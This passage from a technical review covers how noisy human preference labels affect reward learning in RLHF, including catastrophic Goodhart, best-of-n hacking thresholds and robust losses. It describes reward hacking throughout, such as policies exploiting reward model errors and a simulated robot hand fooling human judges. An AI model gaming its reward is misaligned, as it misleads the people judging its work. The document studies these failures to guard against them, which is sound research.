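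Much of the collapse seems to depend on the filter, though. With PEBBLE, a similar method without a filter, HalfCheetah's return at 40% was 234 under uniform noise and 188 under margin noise. Returns varied by about 150 between runs in both conditions, so the difference could be chance. RIME was built with uniform noise in mind, and Li and colleagues report that methods without a filter often did better than RIME on feature-dependent noise.

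Margin noise is also an odd model of human error. People find it hard to compare options that are close in true reward or look alike, but to produce margin noise, a teacher would have to know the reward model's current scores. For adversarial noise, the teacher would also have to know the correct labels, yet it did less harm than uniform noise on Walker at every noise level.

The paper's summary figures should be read with some caution. With 10% of labels reversed, other kinds of noise gave lower returns than uniform noise in 20 of 24 comparisons on the walking and running tasks, and in all 15 on the robot arm. At 20%, the counts fell to 11 of 24 and 8 of 15. All the comparisons within a task share the same five runs with uniform noise, so a few lucky runs could make every other kind of noise look worse. For one type of hybrid noise, the researchers tried several mixtures and reported the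 "optimum" one for each case, which probably overstates the harm a typical mixture would do.

Some structured noise was clearly less harmful than uniform noise. Magnitude noise did much less damage on all three arm tasks. Li and colleagues suggest that the filter can detect these errors more easily because the wrong labels have something in common. Similarity noise was less harmful on Walker, probably because similar clips tend to have similar rewards, so confusing them does little harm.

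One experiment used Qwen 2.5 VL, a family of models that interpret images, instead of a scripted teacher to compare pictures from CartPole, a task in which a cart balances a pole. The smallest model was wrong 45.8% of the time, close to chance, but mostly on pairs of nearly identical pictures. A policy trained on its labels still reached a return of −201, compared with −2,237 under uniform noise at the same error rate (returns closer to zero are better).

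The number of labels a developer needs depends heavily on how the errors are distributed. Suppose the model guessed on 91.6% of pairs and was always right on the other 8.4%, which would give the same error rate. The developer would need about 12 times as many labels to get the same number of useful ones. If the errors were spread evenly instead, the formula in the previous section, 1/(1 − 2e)², implies that ordering closely matched items would take about 140 times as many.

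This advantage didn't extend to the larger models. The middle-sized one was wrong 7% of the time, but its policy did worse than one trained with 7% uniform noise (−158 against −22). The largest was wrong 0.8% of the time and also did slightly worse than the matching uniform noise. Li and colleagues ran each of the larger models only once, so these comparisons are weak. In a harder task, pushing a football into a goal with a robot arm, all three models made mistakes on at least 29% of pairs and no policy learned the task. In one example, a model failed to detect that the ball was already in the goal. Li and colleagues attribute this to its limited image understanding, so repeating the question might not help.

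### If networks tolerate random noise, why worry about human error?

People in online discussions of AI safety have argued about how much these errors matter. One side points out that deep networks tolerate bad labels well, and can learn to recognise handwritten digits even when each image has twenty random labels for every correct one. One could infer that ordinary human mistakes would make a reward model only slightly worse.

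This tolerance depends on the correct label remaining the most common one. In the digit example, if the twenty random labels are spread evenly over the ten digits, each digit gets two. The correct digit gets one more, for a total of three, so a network that learns the most common label for that image will be right.

The same amount of noise in comparisons would leave 11 of every 21 labels correct. A majority would still favour the better item, but ordering closely matched items would take about 440 times as many labels. Reward learning can therefore tolerate random noise, but it may need many more labels to do so. The failed CartPole policy is an example of what can happen when there are too few.

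The other side replies that human errors are regular, and often simple enough to describe in a sentence, so a network can learn them. If people labelled every 7 with a crossbar as a 1, then 1 would be the most common label for those images, and a network would learn to repeat the mistake. Likewise, the reward model that best predicts human judgements has to predict the systematic errors in them. In a well-known example, a simulated robot hand learned to hover between the camera and a ball, so that human judges thought it was holding the ball.

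People who are less worried accept that systems will learn some of these errors, such as a preference for flattery, but doubt that the result has to be catastrophic. They argue that the robot hand learned its behaviour from scratch, while a language model starts from human text and developers penalise it for moving far from that starting point. People who are more worried reply that training on so much human writing also gives a model more information about how people can be fooled.

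The reply is right about the narrower question of what the reward model learns. The length example shows that a regular error remains however many labels are collected, and tolerance of random noise does not protect against it. But while developers can only average out random errors, they can correct for a bias they know about, as the simulations by Chan and colleagues suggest, so the dangerous errors are the regular ones that nobody has noticed.

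How much harm such an error does depends on which answers the policy goes on to produce, so neither side's argument can determine it. A bonus of 0.3 points per 100 tokens makes little difference among answers of similar length, but if training pushes the policy towards 5,000-token answers, it adds 15 points to each one.

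## What happens when a policy is optimised against the learned reward?

Training makes a policy more likely to produce outputs that score highly, whether because they are good or because the reward model overrates them. The policy's gain in true reward depends largely on the reward model's biggest errors, which can be very different from the teacher's errors.

### The teacher's error and the reward model's error

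The teacher makes errors when judging items, and these do damage by producing wrong labels or ratings. The reward model's error is the difference between the score it gives an output after training and that output's true reward. Only the reward model's error affects the policy directly.

Heavy-tailed teacher errors don't by themselves make the reward model's errors heavy-tailed, because even a huge error reverses at most one comparison label. With plenty of labels, such errors can instead shrink large gaps in the learned reward. If a teacher has unit-scale Cauchy errors and A is better than B by 1,000, the teacher still prefers B in about one comparison in 1,600. A Bradley–Terry model trained only on this pair would learn a gap of 7.4.

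A heavy tail can enter the learned reward if teachers give ratings on an unbounded scale, because least squares fits extreme ratings closely. It can also enter indirectly, if a developer who expects gross mistakes assumes a Cauchy link, which exaggerates large gaps wherever the teachers are in fact reliable.

A reward model can also make huge errors when its teachers make only small ones. A slightly wrong weight on a feature produces a large error when the feature takes an extreme value. If answer lengths were heavy-tailed, the learned length bonus from the previous section would be a heavy-tailed error, even if the teacher never misjudged an ordinary answer by more than a point or two. A finite dataset also gives little information about unusual outputs, so their scores depend on how the network happens to generalise. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) names both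 insufficient data and human biases as causes of reward error.

A model with a limited input length has finitely many possible inputs, so its errors have a maximum and can't strictly be heavy-tailed. Kwa and colleagues treat errors as effectively heavy-tailed if they reach large enough values and a heavy-tailed distribution describes them well over that range.

### How much of a high score is real

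The proxy reward is U = V + X, where V is the true reward and X is the reward model's error. We measure V and X relative to their averages under the starting policy, so each has mean zero. We want to know the expected true reward of an output whose proxy reward is u.

Suppose first that V and X are independent Gaussians. The most probable way to split u into a true part v and an error u − v minimises

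v²/Var(V) + (u − v)²/Var(X).

Setting the derivative to zero gives v = u × Var(V)/(Var(V) + Var(X)). Because the conditional distribution of V is itself Gaussian, this is also its mean:

expected V at score u = u × Var(V)/(Var(V) + Var(X)).

If V and the error have equal variance, an output that scores 6 has an expected true reward of 3. If the error variance is four times the variance of V, the expected true reward is 1.2. The score is higher than the expected true reward in both cases, but outputs with higher scores are still better on average.

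Heavy-tailed errors behave differently. Suppose we keep only outputs that score above a high threshold t, and V has a much lighter tail than X. An output with true reward v passes if its error exceeds t − v. For large t,

P(X > t − v) ≈ P(X > t) × (1 + h(t)v),

where h(t) is the hazard rate of X, meaning its probability density at t divided by the probability that it exceeds t. A good output is therefore slightly more likely to pass than a bad one, by an amount proportional to h(t). Averaging v with these weights gives

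expected V above t ≈ Var(V) × h(t).

If the probability that X exceeds x falls as 1/x³, a power law with exponent 3, the hazard rate is 3/t. With Var(V) = 1, the expected true reward is about 0.3 at t = 10 and 0.03 at t = 100. Raising the threshold makes the selected outputs worse because almost every output that passes a very high threshold does so through a huge error that is independent of V.

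The table compares three kinds of error when V is Gaussian with variance 1. Laplace errors are the borderline case between the other two, with tails that fall exponentially and a constant hazard rate.

| Threshold | Gaussian error, variance 1 | Laplace error, scale 1 | Power-law error, exponent 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5.1 | 1.0 | 0.3 |
| 100 | 50 | 1.0 | 0.03 |

### Catastrophic Goodhart

RLHF relies on a KL penalty with weight τ, rather than a threshold, to keep the policy away from outputs that the reward model misjudges. Kwa and colleagues proved that the penalty can't guarantee this when the proxy reward is heavy-tailed. Some policies then get arbitrarily high proxy reward with almost no KL divergence, while their true reward stays close to the starting policy's. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good one when it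 becomes a target.

The construction uses a policy that almost always behaves like the starting model but occasionally produces an output whose error exceeds a very large threshold t. In this example, the errors follow the power law above, starting from X = 1, and the policy produces these high-error outputs with probability 5/t.

| Threshold t | Probability before | Probability after | Gain in average proxy reward | KL divergence |
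|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in a million | 1 in 20 | 7.4 | 0.49 |
| 1,000 | 1 in a billion | 1 in 200 | 7.5 | 0.072 |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in 10¹⁸ | 1 in 200,000 | 7.5 | 0.00014 |

The gain hardly changes, because the outputs become rarer as fast as their scores rise. Their contribution to the KL divergence is roughly

probability after × ln(probability after / probability before).

The first factor shrinks in proportion to 1/t. The logarithm grows, but for any heavy-tailed error it grows more slowly than t, so the product goes to zero. If the probability falls slightly more slowly than 1/t, the gain becomes unlimited as well. With Gaussian errors of standard deviation 1, by contrast, a gain of 7.5 requires a KL divergence of at least 7.5²/2 ≈ 28.

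The true reward V hardly changes because it is light-tailed, so a policy with a small KL divergence can't raise its average much. If V is Gaussian with variance 1, a policy with KL divergence K can raise the average of V by at most √(2K), which is 0.017 in the last row.

Kwa and colleagues prove six theorems, which differ in whether they need V and X to be independent.

| Theorem | Assumption about tails | Independence | Conclusion |
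|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 3 | Heavy-tailed proxy reward with a finite mean | Not needed | Unlimited proxy reward is possible at almost no KL divergence |
| 2 | Light-tailed V | Not needed | Little KL divergence means little change in V |
| 4 | Light-tailed V and X, with V unbounded | Needed | V grows without limit as the KL penalty weakens |
| 5 | Heavy-tailed X, and V with a sufficiently lighter tail | Needed | Selecting above a rising threshold returns V to its starting average |
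| 6 | X with a tail thinner than any exponential, and V unbounded | Needed | V grows without limit as the threshold rises |

Theorem 1 applies to any distribution of numbers, and Theorem 3 extends it to language models, where each token adds to the text predictably and the reward depends only on the finished text.

Theorem 4 has a short explanation when the optimal policy exists. That policy multiplies the starting probability of each output by a factor proportional to exp(U/τ), which equals exp(V/τ) × exp(X/τ). If X is independent of V, the second factor doesn't change the distribution of V. Optimising for the error uses up some of the permitted KL divergence but doesn't reduce the true reward. If V and X are independent Gaussians with variance 1, a KL divergence of 4 raises the average true reward by 2, compared with 2.8 if the reward model made no errors.

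The heavy-tailed result shows that the training objective has bad solutions, but not that training finds them. In the last row of the table, the starting model produces a suitable output once in 10¹⁸ attempts, so a training algorithm that learns from samples would never encounter one. Kwa and colleagues acknowledge that the outcome depends on how training proceeds. They think the proxy reward and the KL divergence are more likely to both grow, in which case the true reward may grow too.

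They worry more about developers who hold the KL divergence at a fixed target. A policy might be able to adjust the quality of its ordinary answers, how often it exploits the reward model, and how extreme those exploits are. With the KL divergence fixed, it could make the exploits more extreme only by making them rarer or by giving up quality. Once the exploits provide most of the proxy reward, giving up quality reduces that reward less.

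A bounded reward rules out the problem but can introduce another. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a stock-trading agent, whose profits really are heavy-tailed. If a developer cuts off extreme rewards, the agent loses the incentive to pursue the largest gains and avoid the largest losses.

### What the tails of real reward models look like

Kwa and colleagues scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens with each of two open reward models, one based on Pythia 1.4B and the other Starling 7B-alpha. They also used Starling to score 16,000 short texts written by Llama 7B-chat. The Pythia model's scores on random tokens and Starling's scores on Llama's texts were approximately normally distributed. Starling's scores on random tokens had a heavier tail than a normal distribution, but the diagnostics did not clearly show how heavy it was.

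Because random sampling rarely reaches the extremes, they also searched for token sequences that Starling scores highly. The best one scored 1.9 points above Llama's average, but its log-probability under Llama was about −1,340, so Llama would almost never write it. A policy that used it 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of 13.35 from Llama and gain about 0.02 points. Choosing the highest-scoring of several ordinary answers gains far more at the same divergence.

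The evidence favours light tails, with two reservations. First, Kwa and colleagues measured the scores, not the errors. The errors could still be heavy-tailed if the true reward cancelled them out, though they consider this unlikely. Second, their search covered a tiny part of the possible inputs. In *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) also describe widely used open reward models as often roughly light-tailed on familiar prompts, but they observed heavier tails when they trained a policy specifically to attack a reward model.

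### A stricter penalty for rare outputs

Zhang and colleagues studied a replacement for the KL penalty. The Rényi divergence of order α, for α above 1, is

1/(α − 1) × ln(average of (new probability / old probability)^(α−1)),

where the average is over the new policy's outputs. KL divergence averages the logarithm of the probability ratio, whereas this formula averages a power of it, so making a very rare output much more likely costs far more. For the three rows of the catastrophic Goodhart table, the Rényi divergence of order 2 is 7.8, 10.1 and 17.0. It rises with the threshold while the KL divergence falls towards zero.

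Their guarantee covers errors whose probability of exceeding t falls at least as fast as exp(−(t/k)^θ), for some scale k. Gaussian tails have θ = 2, exponential tails have θ = 1, and values below 1 allow heavy tails. For a fixed Rényi divergence D, the gain in proxy reward is at most a constant times (D + another constant)^(1/θ). Power laws have heavier tails than any such distribution, so the theorem excludes the example above. For order 2, however, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality covers any proxy reward with finite variance, since the gain can't exceed

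√(variance × (e^D − 1)).

Both results limit how far the proxy reward can rise. Neither implies that the true reward rises with it.

Zhang and colleagues trained a language model with 1.5 billion parameters against a small reward model and took the gold reward from a stronger one. Since the small model's scores weren't heavy-tailed, the researchers stretched them by raising each score's magnitude to the power 6, 8 or 10 and keeping its sign. The eighth power, for example, leaves a score of 1 unchanged but turns a score of 3 into 6,561. Under the KL penalty, the gold reward first rose and then collapsed as the policy moved away from the starting model. Under Rényi penalties of order 2 to 10, it generally rose and levelled off.

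The comparison may overstate the benefit of the Rényi penalty. All runs used the same penalty weight, and Rényi divergence of order above 1 is never smaller than KL divergence, so the Rényi penalty was stricter as well as different in kind. Stretching the scores preserves their order, so the original and stretched reward models would have the same accuracy on any set of comparisons, yet training against them gave very different results.

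### Errors that depend on quality

In experiments by Gao, Schulman and Hilton in 2023, the gold reward rose at first and then fell as a policy optimised against a learned reward model moved further from the starting model. This contradicts what Theorem 4 seems to imply if reward models have light-tailed errors, which is that more optimisation keeps raising the true reward. Kwa and colleagues suspect that the independence assumption fails, because outputs with a large positive error may also tend to be bad.

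Errors can cause trouble even if they don't favour bad outputs on average. Suppose a third of outputs have a true reward of −1, a third 0 and a third 1. The errors are Gaussian with mean zero for every output, but their standard deviation is 2 for the worst group and 1 for the others. The reward model is less accurate on bad outputs, perhaps because its training data contained few of them.

| Threshold for the proxy reward | Average true reward above it |
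|---|---|
| None | 0 |
| 2 | 0.37 |
| 3 | 0.00 |
| 4 | −0.64 |
| 6 | −1.00 |

Selecting outputs that score above a moderate threshold helps, but almost every output that scores above 6 comes from the worst group. The reward model would still score a random good output higher than a random bad one 81% of the time. An earlier section showed that symmetric, independent errors with unequal spread can't make the worse of two outputs more likely to score higher. But with such errors, selecting only the highest scores can still favour worse outputs.

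Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, prove the general version for bounded true rewards. When the spread of Gaussian errors depends on the true reward, selecting ever higher scores leads to the outputs whose errors have the largest spread, whatever their quality. If these outputs are worse than average, strong selection is worse than choosing at random. This failure can occur without heavy-tailed or biased errors.

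Kwa and colleagues give a related example in which the true reward V is a standard Gaussian, and the error has a variance of 4 when V is between −1 and 1 and is zero otherwise. They say that the true reward approaches 0 as the threshold rises, but the result for bounded rewards implies that it approaches 1, the top of the noisy range. In either case, V stops growing even though every error is light-tailed and averages zero.

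### Choosing the best of n answers

The simplest way to optimise against a reward model is best-of-n selection, which requires no training. A language model writes n answers to a prompt, and the developer keeps the one with the highest score. The choice depends only on the order of the scores, so stretching them as Zhang and colleagues did would not change which answer is kept.

If we rank all the answers a model might give by score and let u be an answer's position from 0 to 1, the position of the chosen answer has density n × u^(n−1). The average true reward of the chosen answer is therefore

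∫ Q(u) × n × u^(n−1) du, from 0 to 1,

where Q(u) is the average true reward of answers at position u. With n = 64, the chosen answer comes from the top 1% about half the time.

Suppose an answer's true reward equals its position u, except that the top 1% are worthless. The integral becomes n/(n + 1) × 0.99^(n+1).

| n | Average true reward |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.49 |
| 10 | 0.81 |
| 64 | 0.51 |
| 100 | 0.36 |
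| 500 | 0.01 |

This reward model orders 98% of pairs correctly, as did the earlier one that ranked the worst answer first. Selecting answers with it helps a lot at n = 10 but is worse than no selection at n = 100.

Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, call the best value of n in such a case the hacking threshold. They prove that the true reward changes direction at most once as n grows. Their algorithm, HedgeTune, finds the peak by solving for the n at which the derivative of the integral is zero. It needs true or gold rewards for a sample of answers, which developers might get from a stronger but slower reward model.

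They tested this with small reward models trained on a larger model's labels, either clean or with 25% noise. In the runs where the gold reward rose and then fell, stopping at the threshold avoided the decline. Some reward models disagreed with the gold reward from the start, and for those it was best not to select at all. Either result can occur with noisy labels, so a developer can't determine the threshold from the share of wrong labels alone.

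Gui and colleagues connect the turning point to the tail of the errors. They assume that the true reward is bounded and that the errors are independent of it. Suppose that 30% of answers are correct, a correct answer is worth 1 and an incorrect one 0. As n grows, the share of correct choices approaches 100% with Gaussian errors. With Laplace errors of scale 1, it levels off at

0.3e / (0.7 + 0.3e) = 54%.

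With heavy-tailed errors, it rises for a while and then returns to 30%.

The return can be slow. In simulations with up to 512 answers, Gui and colleagues found that the true reward declined at every correlation they tried when the errors followed Student's t distribution with 2.5 to 6 degrees of freedom (fewer degrees of freedom mean heavier tails). With 30 degrees of freedom, the true reward was still rising at 512 answers. It would eventually fall, so a test with a limited number of answers can't show that larger numbers are safe.

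They also examined 13 learned reward models on public data, using five tasks and 32 answers to each prompt. They measured tail calibration, here the share of correct answers among the four highest-scored minus the share among all 32. A negative value means that the top four are correct less often than average. Six of the 65 combinations of model and task had negative values, all in code generation. One model did best at n = 2 and had lost 5.9 percentage points of correctness by n = 32. Three others reduced correctness as soon as n exceeded 1, with losses of 7.6 to 17.1 points. One of those three was a 7B Starling model, apparently the one whose scores Kwa and colleagues had found to be approximately normal.

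The shape of the score distribution is therefore a poor predictor of where a limit on n would help. Gui and colleagues tested several predictors on held-out data, using a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect prediction scores 1. Tail calibration scored 0.98, while the spread of the highest scores reached only 0.36. Ordinary ranking accuracy scored 0.97, statistically indistinguishable from tail calibration. In principle, a model can rank answers accurately and still have a bad tail, as in the example above, but in these data the models with bad tails also tended to rank answers badly.

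### More labels and noisier labels

A reward model trained on more comparisons should withstand more optimisation. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, worked out how much more. In their theory, the true rewards of possible answers are independent Gaussians with standard deviation s. The largest achievable gain is roughly

s × √(2 × min(K, ln(pM))),

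where K is the permitted KL divergence, M is the number of comparisons and p is the share of answers relevant to a given prompt.

One limit comes from the KL divergence, since a divergence of K can raise the average of a Gaussian by at most s√(2K). The other comes from the number of labels, since M comparisons involve at most 2M different answers, and the best of m Gaussian values is only about s√(2 ln m) above average. Once K exceeds ln(pM), the policy moves further from the starting model than the labels can guide it.

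The formula implies strongly diminishing returns. With p = 1, raising M from 600 to 300,000 increases the limit by only 40%.

To test the prediction, Aouad and colleagues used a reward model with 70 billion parameters as the gold reward and trained smaller models on its preferences. They varied the number of comparisons, M, from 600 to 300,000 and recorded the highest gold reward each small model reached as optimisation increased. For the smallest reward model and best-of-n selection, a curve in √(ln M) explained 99.2% of the variation in these peaks, compared with 57.1% for a straight line in M.

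They then repeated the experiment with noisy labels drawn from the Bradley–Terry model. The noise changed 33.6% of the 300,000 labels, but the same curve still explained 95.1% of the variation. A curve in ln M did about as well (95.4%), so the noisy data are better evidence of slow growth than of the exact formula. These percentages describe only the shape of the curve, so noise could lower every point and leave the fit equally good.

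The result is encouraging only for errors that average out, because the noise was independent across labels and fell mostly on pairs with similar gold rewards. The experiment involved no human teachers, and it replaced reinforcement learning with best-of-n selection and a mathematical approximation to the KL-penalised policy. The gold rewards weren't exactly Gaussian, so the trend doesn't seem to depend strictly on that assumption.

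### Errors that help training

In *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) argue that some reward errors speed up learning, whereas this report has so far treated them as harmless at best. Their argument concerns policy gradient methods, which adjust the policy in small steps and are the usual way of training language models by reinforcement learning.

In the simplest version of their model, each output has a number called a logit that determines its probability, and training changes the logit at the rate

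probability of the output × (its reward − current average reward).

A common output can gain probability faster than a rare one with a higher reward. Suppose a policy gives a worthless answer 50% of the time, a mediocre answer worth 0.5 49% of the time and an excellent answer worth 1 only 1% of the time. The average reward is 0.255. The mediocre answer's logit rises at a rate of 0.49 × (0.5 − 0.255) = 0.12, and the excellent answer's at 0.01 × (1 − 0.255) = 0.007. Training at first concentrates on the mediocre answer, and Shang and colleagues prove that a policy can remain stuck near such an answer for an arbitrarily long time.

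Now suppose the reward model wrongly scores the mediocre answer at 0. The average learned reward falls to 0.01, and only the excellent answer scores above it. Its logit rises at a rate of 0.0099 while the other two fall, so the error stops the policy from moving towards the mediocre answer.

Shang and colleagues also identify errors that make little difference. If an output scores below the policy's current average, training usually makes it less likely, and the size of the error in its score hardly matters. Errors on outputs that the starting model almost never produces also have little effect, though how rare the output has to be depends on how long training lasts. This is consistent with catastrophic Goodhart, which relies on exactly such outputs, because Shang and colleagues assume rewards between −1 and 1, so an enormous score can't make up for an output's rarity.

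By the same reasoning, overrating a bad but common answer can delay training even if the best answer still has the highest score. This error counts as minor when judged by ordinary accuracy. Partial credit can backfire for similar reasons when the starting model produces partly correct solutions much more often than fully correct ones.

The theory makes strong simplifications, including a single prompt, a simple kind of policy and exact knowledge of the average reward. It also gives developers no reason to prefer noisy teachers, because an error helps only if it falls on the right output for the particular starting model. Shang and colleagues used their categories to weight a reward model's ranking mistakes by likely harm. This weighted accuracy usually predicted a language model's performance after RLHF better than ordinary accuracy did, though the correlation was sometimes still weak.

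## Which training methods tolerate such errors?

Developers can limit the damage from teachers' errors by changing the loss, discarding suspicious labels or modelling the teachers more closely. All of these methods need an assumption to distinguish errors from genuine preferences. For instance, a developer might assume that mistakes occur at a known rate, that gross errors are rare, or that similar answers deserve similar labels.

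### Mistakes at a known rate

In their 2017 paper on learning from human preferences, Christiano and colleagues assumed that teachers answer at random 10% of the time. Half of those random answers are right by luck, so this amounts to reversing 5% of labels. If the gap is the chosen item's score minus the rejected item's, the label has probability

0.05 + 0.9 × σ(gap).

This probability never falls below 0.05, so the loss from one label never exceeds −ln 0.05 ≈ 3.0. Under the ordinary Bradley–Terry loss, a label that contradicts a score gap of 10 produces a loss of 10.0.

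When the reward model scores one option 5 points above the other and the label prefers the lower-scored one, the slope of the loss is 0.99 under the ordinary loss and 0.11 under this loss, so the label changes the scores much less. The drawback is that a correct label has an equally small effect when the reward model is confidently wrong about the pair.

Another approach is to correct the loss itself. If slips reverse each label with a known probability e, the corrected loss is

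[(1 − e) × loss on the given label − e × loss on the reversed label] / (1 − 2e).

On average, this equals the ordinary loss on the true label. The given label is correct with probability 1 − e and reversed with probability e, so the true label's loss has an average weight of [(1 − e)² − e²]/(1 − 2e) = 1, and the other label's loss has an average weight of [−e(1 − e) + e(1 − e)]/(1 − 2e) = 0.

If the developer guesses e wrongly, the order within a well-sampled pair stays right as long as the true and assumed rates are both below one half, but the size of the gap changes. The table shows what the corrected loss learns when the true gap is 2 and slips reverse 10% of labels.

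| Assumed rate of reversals | Learned gap |
|---|---|
| 0% | 1.42 |
| 5% | 1.65 |
| 10% | 2.00 |
| 15% | 2.67 |
| 20% | No finite value |

In the last row, the better item wins 80.5% of comparisons, more than the 80% maximum if slips reversed 20% of labels. The loss then keeps falling as the gap grows.

The same thing happens even when e is correct if each pair has only one label. The correction adds a constant e/(1 − 2e) to every label's pull on the model, even if the model already fits that label. The constant is 0.125 at 10% noise and 2 at 40%. Nothing offsets it when a pair has one label, whereas repeated labels of the same pair pull in both directions and largely cancel.

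Label smoothing trains the model to give each label a probability of 1 − e instead of 1. This stops a single label from producing an unlimited gap in reward, but it doesn't correct for the noise. With 10% of labels reversed and e = 10%, a true gap of 2 shrinks to 1.07, while the ordinary loss shrinks it to 1.42.

### A few gross errors

Bukharin, Hong and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback*, assume that most labels follow the Bradley–Terry model and a few are arbitrarily wrong. Their method, R3M, gives each comparison its own offset δ, so that the label's probability becomes σ(gap + δ). It also adds a penalty of λ|δ| to the loss, which keeps an offset at zero unless the label is hard to explain without one. For a given gap, the best offset is

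δ = max(ln(1/λ − 1) − gap, 0).

With λ = 0.3, R3M gives an offset of 5.8 to a label that contradicts a scored gap of 5. Whenever the offset is positive, the label's pull is exactly λ, so R3M in effect caps every label's pull at λ. The table compares R3M with the other losses.

| Scored gap that the label contradicts | Ordinary loss | 10% random answers | Corrected loss, e = 5% | R3M, λ = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
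| 2 | 0.88 | 0.60 | 0.94 | 0.30 |
| 5 | 0.99 | 0.11 | 1.05 | 0.30 |
| 10 | 1.00 | 0.001 | 1.06 | 0.30 |

The corrected loss is right on average over many labels, but it doesn't limit the influence of any single label. A gross error has slightly more influence under it than under the ordinary loss.

Bukharin and colleagues prove a bound on the squared error in the learned rewards that grows with the fraction of labels that are corrupted. The bound shrinks to zero only if errors become rarer as the dataset grows. If teachers always get 10% of labels badly wrong, it doesn't shrink to zero. The theorem also requires a penalty so high that the best offsets are all zero. This makes the method identical to using the ordinary loss, so the theorem as stated doesn't show that offsets help.

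The experiments are better evidence. Bukharin and colleagues trained three simulated robots with three kinds of noisy teacher, each at three noise levels, and R3M earned a higher normalised return than the ordinary loss in 26 of the 27 cases. The largest gain, from 0.36 to 0.65, came on the Hopper task with very noisy Bradley–Terry labels, although R3M was designed for rare gross errors rather than this kind of noise. They chose each method's settings using the true return, which may favour R3M because it has an extra setting to tune.

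One of the teachers made gross errors by reversing the labels on the pairs with the largest true gaps. In a batch of 64 pairs, the three noise levels would reverse 4, 8 or 16 labels. At the highest level, gross errors were no longer rare and neither method learned much. R3M's returns were 0.16 to 0.26, compared with 0.08 to 0.21 for the ordinary loss.

*RIME* removes suspicious labels altogether. Suppose the reward model's loss on correct labels is never above ρ, so it gives each of them a probability of at least e^(−ρ). It then gives any wrong label a probability of at most 1 − e^(−ρ), and the loss on a wrong label is at least

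−ln(1 − e^(−ρ)) ≈ −ln ρ + ρ/2.

The method sets ρ to the largest loss among the labels it trusted in the previous update. With ρ = 0.1, the threshold is a loss of 2.35, which corresponds to a predicted probability of 9.5% for the label. The method then adds an allowance, which shrinks during training, to protect correct labels on unfamiliar behaviour. It discards labels whose loss exceeds the resulting threshold, unless their predicted probability is below 1 in 1,000, in which case it reverses them and trains on them.

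The argument for filtering holds only if the model already predicts correct labels well. If it has learned a bias early, the filter may discard correct labels that contradict the bias and keep wrong ones that fit it. Filtering can also exaggerate reward gaps. At a true gap of 2, a Bradley–Terry teacher picks the worse item 12% of the time. If the filter removed all of those labels, the remaining labels would set no upper limit on the gap. In experiments by Li and colleagues, methods without a filter often did better than RIME when errors depended on the items.

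### Errors that vary by item

Some losses tolerate error rates that differ between pairs, without any estimate of those rates. Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026), in *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, study one based on how often a reward function agrees with a person's comparisons. The loss on one label is

1 − tanh(α × gap),

where α sets how sharply the loss changes with the gap. As α grows, the loss approaches 0 for a correctly ordered pair and 2 for a wrongly ordered one. For any α, the losses on a label and on its reverse add up to 2. So if L is the loss on the correct label and the teacher is wrong with probability η, the expected loss is

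(1 − η)L + η(2 − L) = 2η + (1 − 2η)L.

If the probability η of a wrong label is the same for every pair and below one half, noise only multiplies the expected loss by a positive number and adds a constant, so the best reward function is the same as without noise.

If η varies, pairs with more noise count less. A pair with 10% errors has a weight of 0.8, and one with 40% errors has a weight of 0.2. The weights don't matter if some reward function can order every pair correctly, because for very large α it brings every L to zero. If no available reward function can order them all correctly, the noise affects which pairs the model gets right. If η exceeds one half for some pairs, their weight is negative, and the loss is lower for the wrong order. A strong bias towards long answers has this effect on pairs where the worse answer is much longer.

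The drawback of this tolerance is that the loss discards information about the size of reward gaps. If more than half the labels for a pair favour one item, the expected loss for that pair alone keeps falling as the gap grows, so majorities of 51% and 99% both push the gap towards infinity.

With human labels, Muslimani and colleagues found no significant gain from the new loss over the ordinary one on their main measures. A simulated lunar lander landed on its pad in 70% of attempts with the new loss and 50% with the ordinary loss, but the results varied so much that the difference could be due to chance (p = 0.29). In the racing game Gran Turismo 7, the new loss significantly reduced the average lap time, from 277.7 to 270.7 seconds. However, the labels in that task always favoured the faster lap, so they contained no teacher errors. The ordinary loss did worse because the reward model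 had only one adjustable weight and couldn't fit some of the correct labels.

Xu, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *When Human Preferences Flip*, estimate an error rate for each comparison. They work mainly with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a language model on preferences without a separate reward model. In their method, FA-DPO, a label has probability

(1 − ε)p + ε(1 − p),

where p is the probability under Bradley–Terry and ε is the chance of a reversal. Christiano and colleagues' formula is the special case where ε is always 5%. Here ε depends on features such as the lengths of the two answers, how predictable their wording is and how far apart the model scores them.

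To test the method, Xu and colleagues reversed labels according to a simulated rule based on such features. The table shows a one-billion-parameter model's accuracy on clean pairs. The chosen and rejected answers in HH Golden are unusually easy to tell apart.

| Training method | UltraFeedback, no added errors | UltraFeedback, 40% reversed | HH Golden, no added errors | HH Golden, 40% reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
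| Ordinary DPO | 68.2% | 51.9% | 98.9% | 58.6% |
| Label smoothing | 67.2% | 53.9% | 99.2% | 60.9% |
| Corrected loss | 70.1% | 47.7% | 96.8% | 56.8% |
| FA-DPO | 73.1% | 70.8% | 99.6% | 98.8% |

The two methods that assume a uniform error rate offered little protection, but the test suited FA-DPO because a logistic rule generated the errors and FA-DPO fitted a logistic rule that used answer length. The differences were also smaller in the text that the models wrote. On UltraFeedback with 40% of labels reversed, a language-model judge preferred ordinary DPO's answers to the starting model's 64% of the time, down from 67% without added errors. FA-DPO reached 70%. Its advantage was clearer with larger models. With Llama-3.1-8B, FA-DPO reached 69% and ordinary DPO 56%.

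FA-DPO has an ambiguity that more labels can't remove. Replacing p with 1 − p and ε with 1 − ε leaves the probability of every label unchanged, so a reversed reward model with a teacher who is usually wrong fits the labels as well as a good reward model with a reliable teacher. The starting point must therefore determine which solution training finds. This may be why it helped to train the error model first, using what the language model had already learned. With 20% of HH Golden labels reversed, accuracy was 97% to 99% with this step and 77% to 85% without it.

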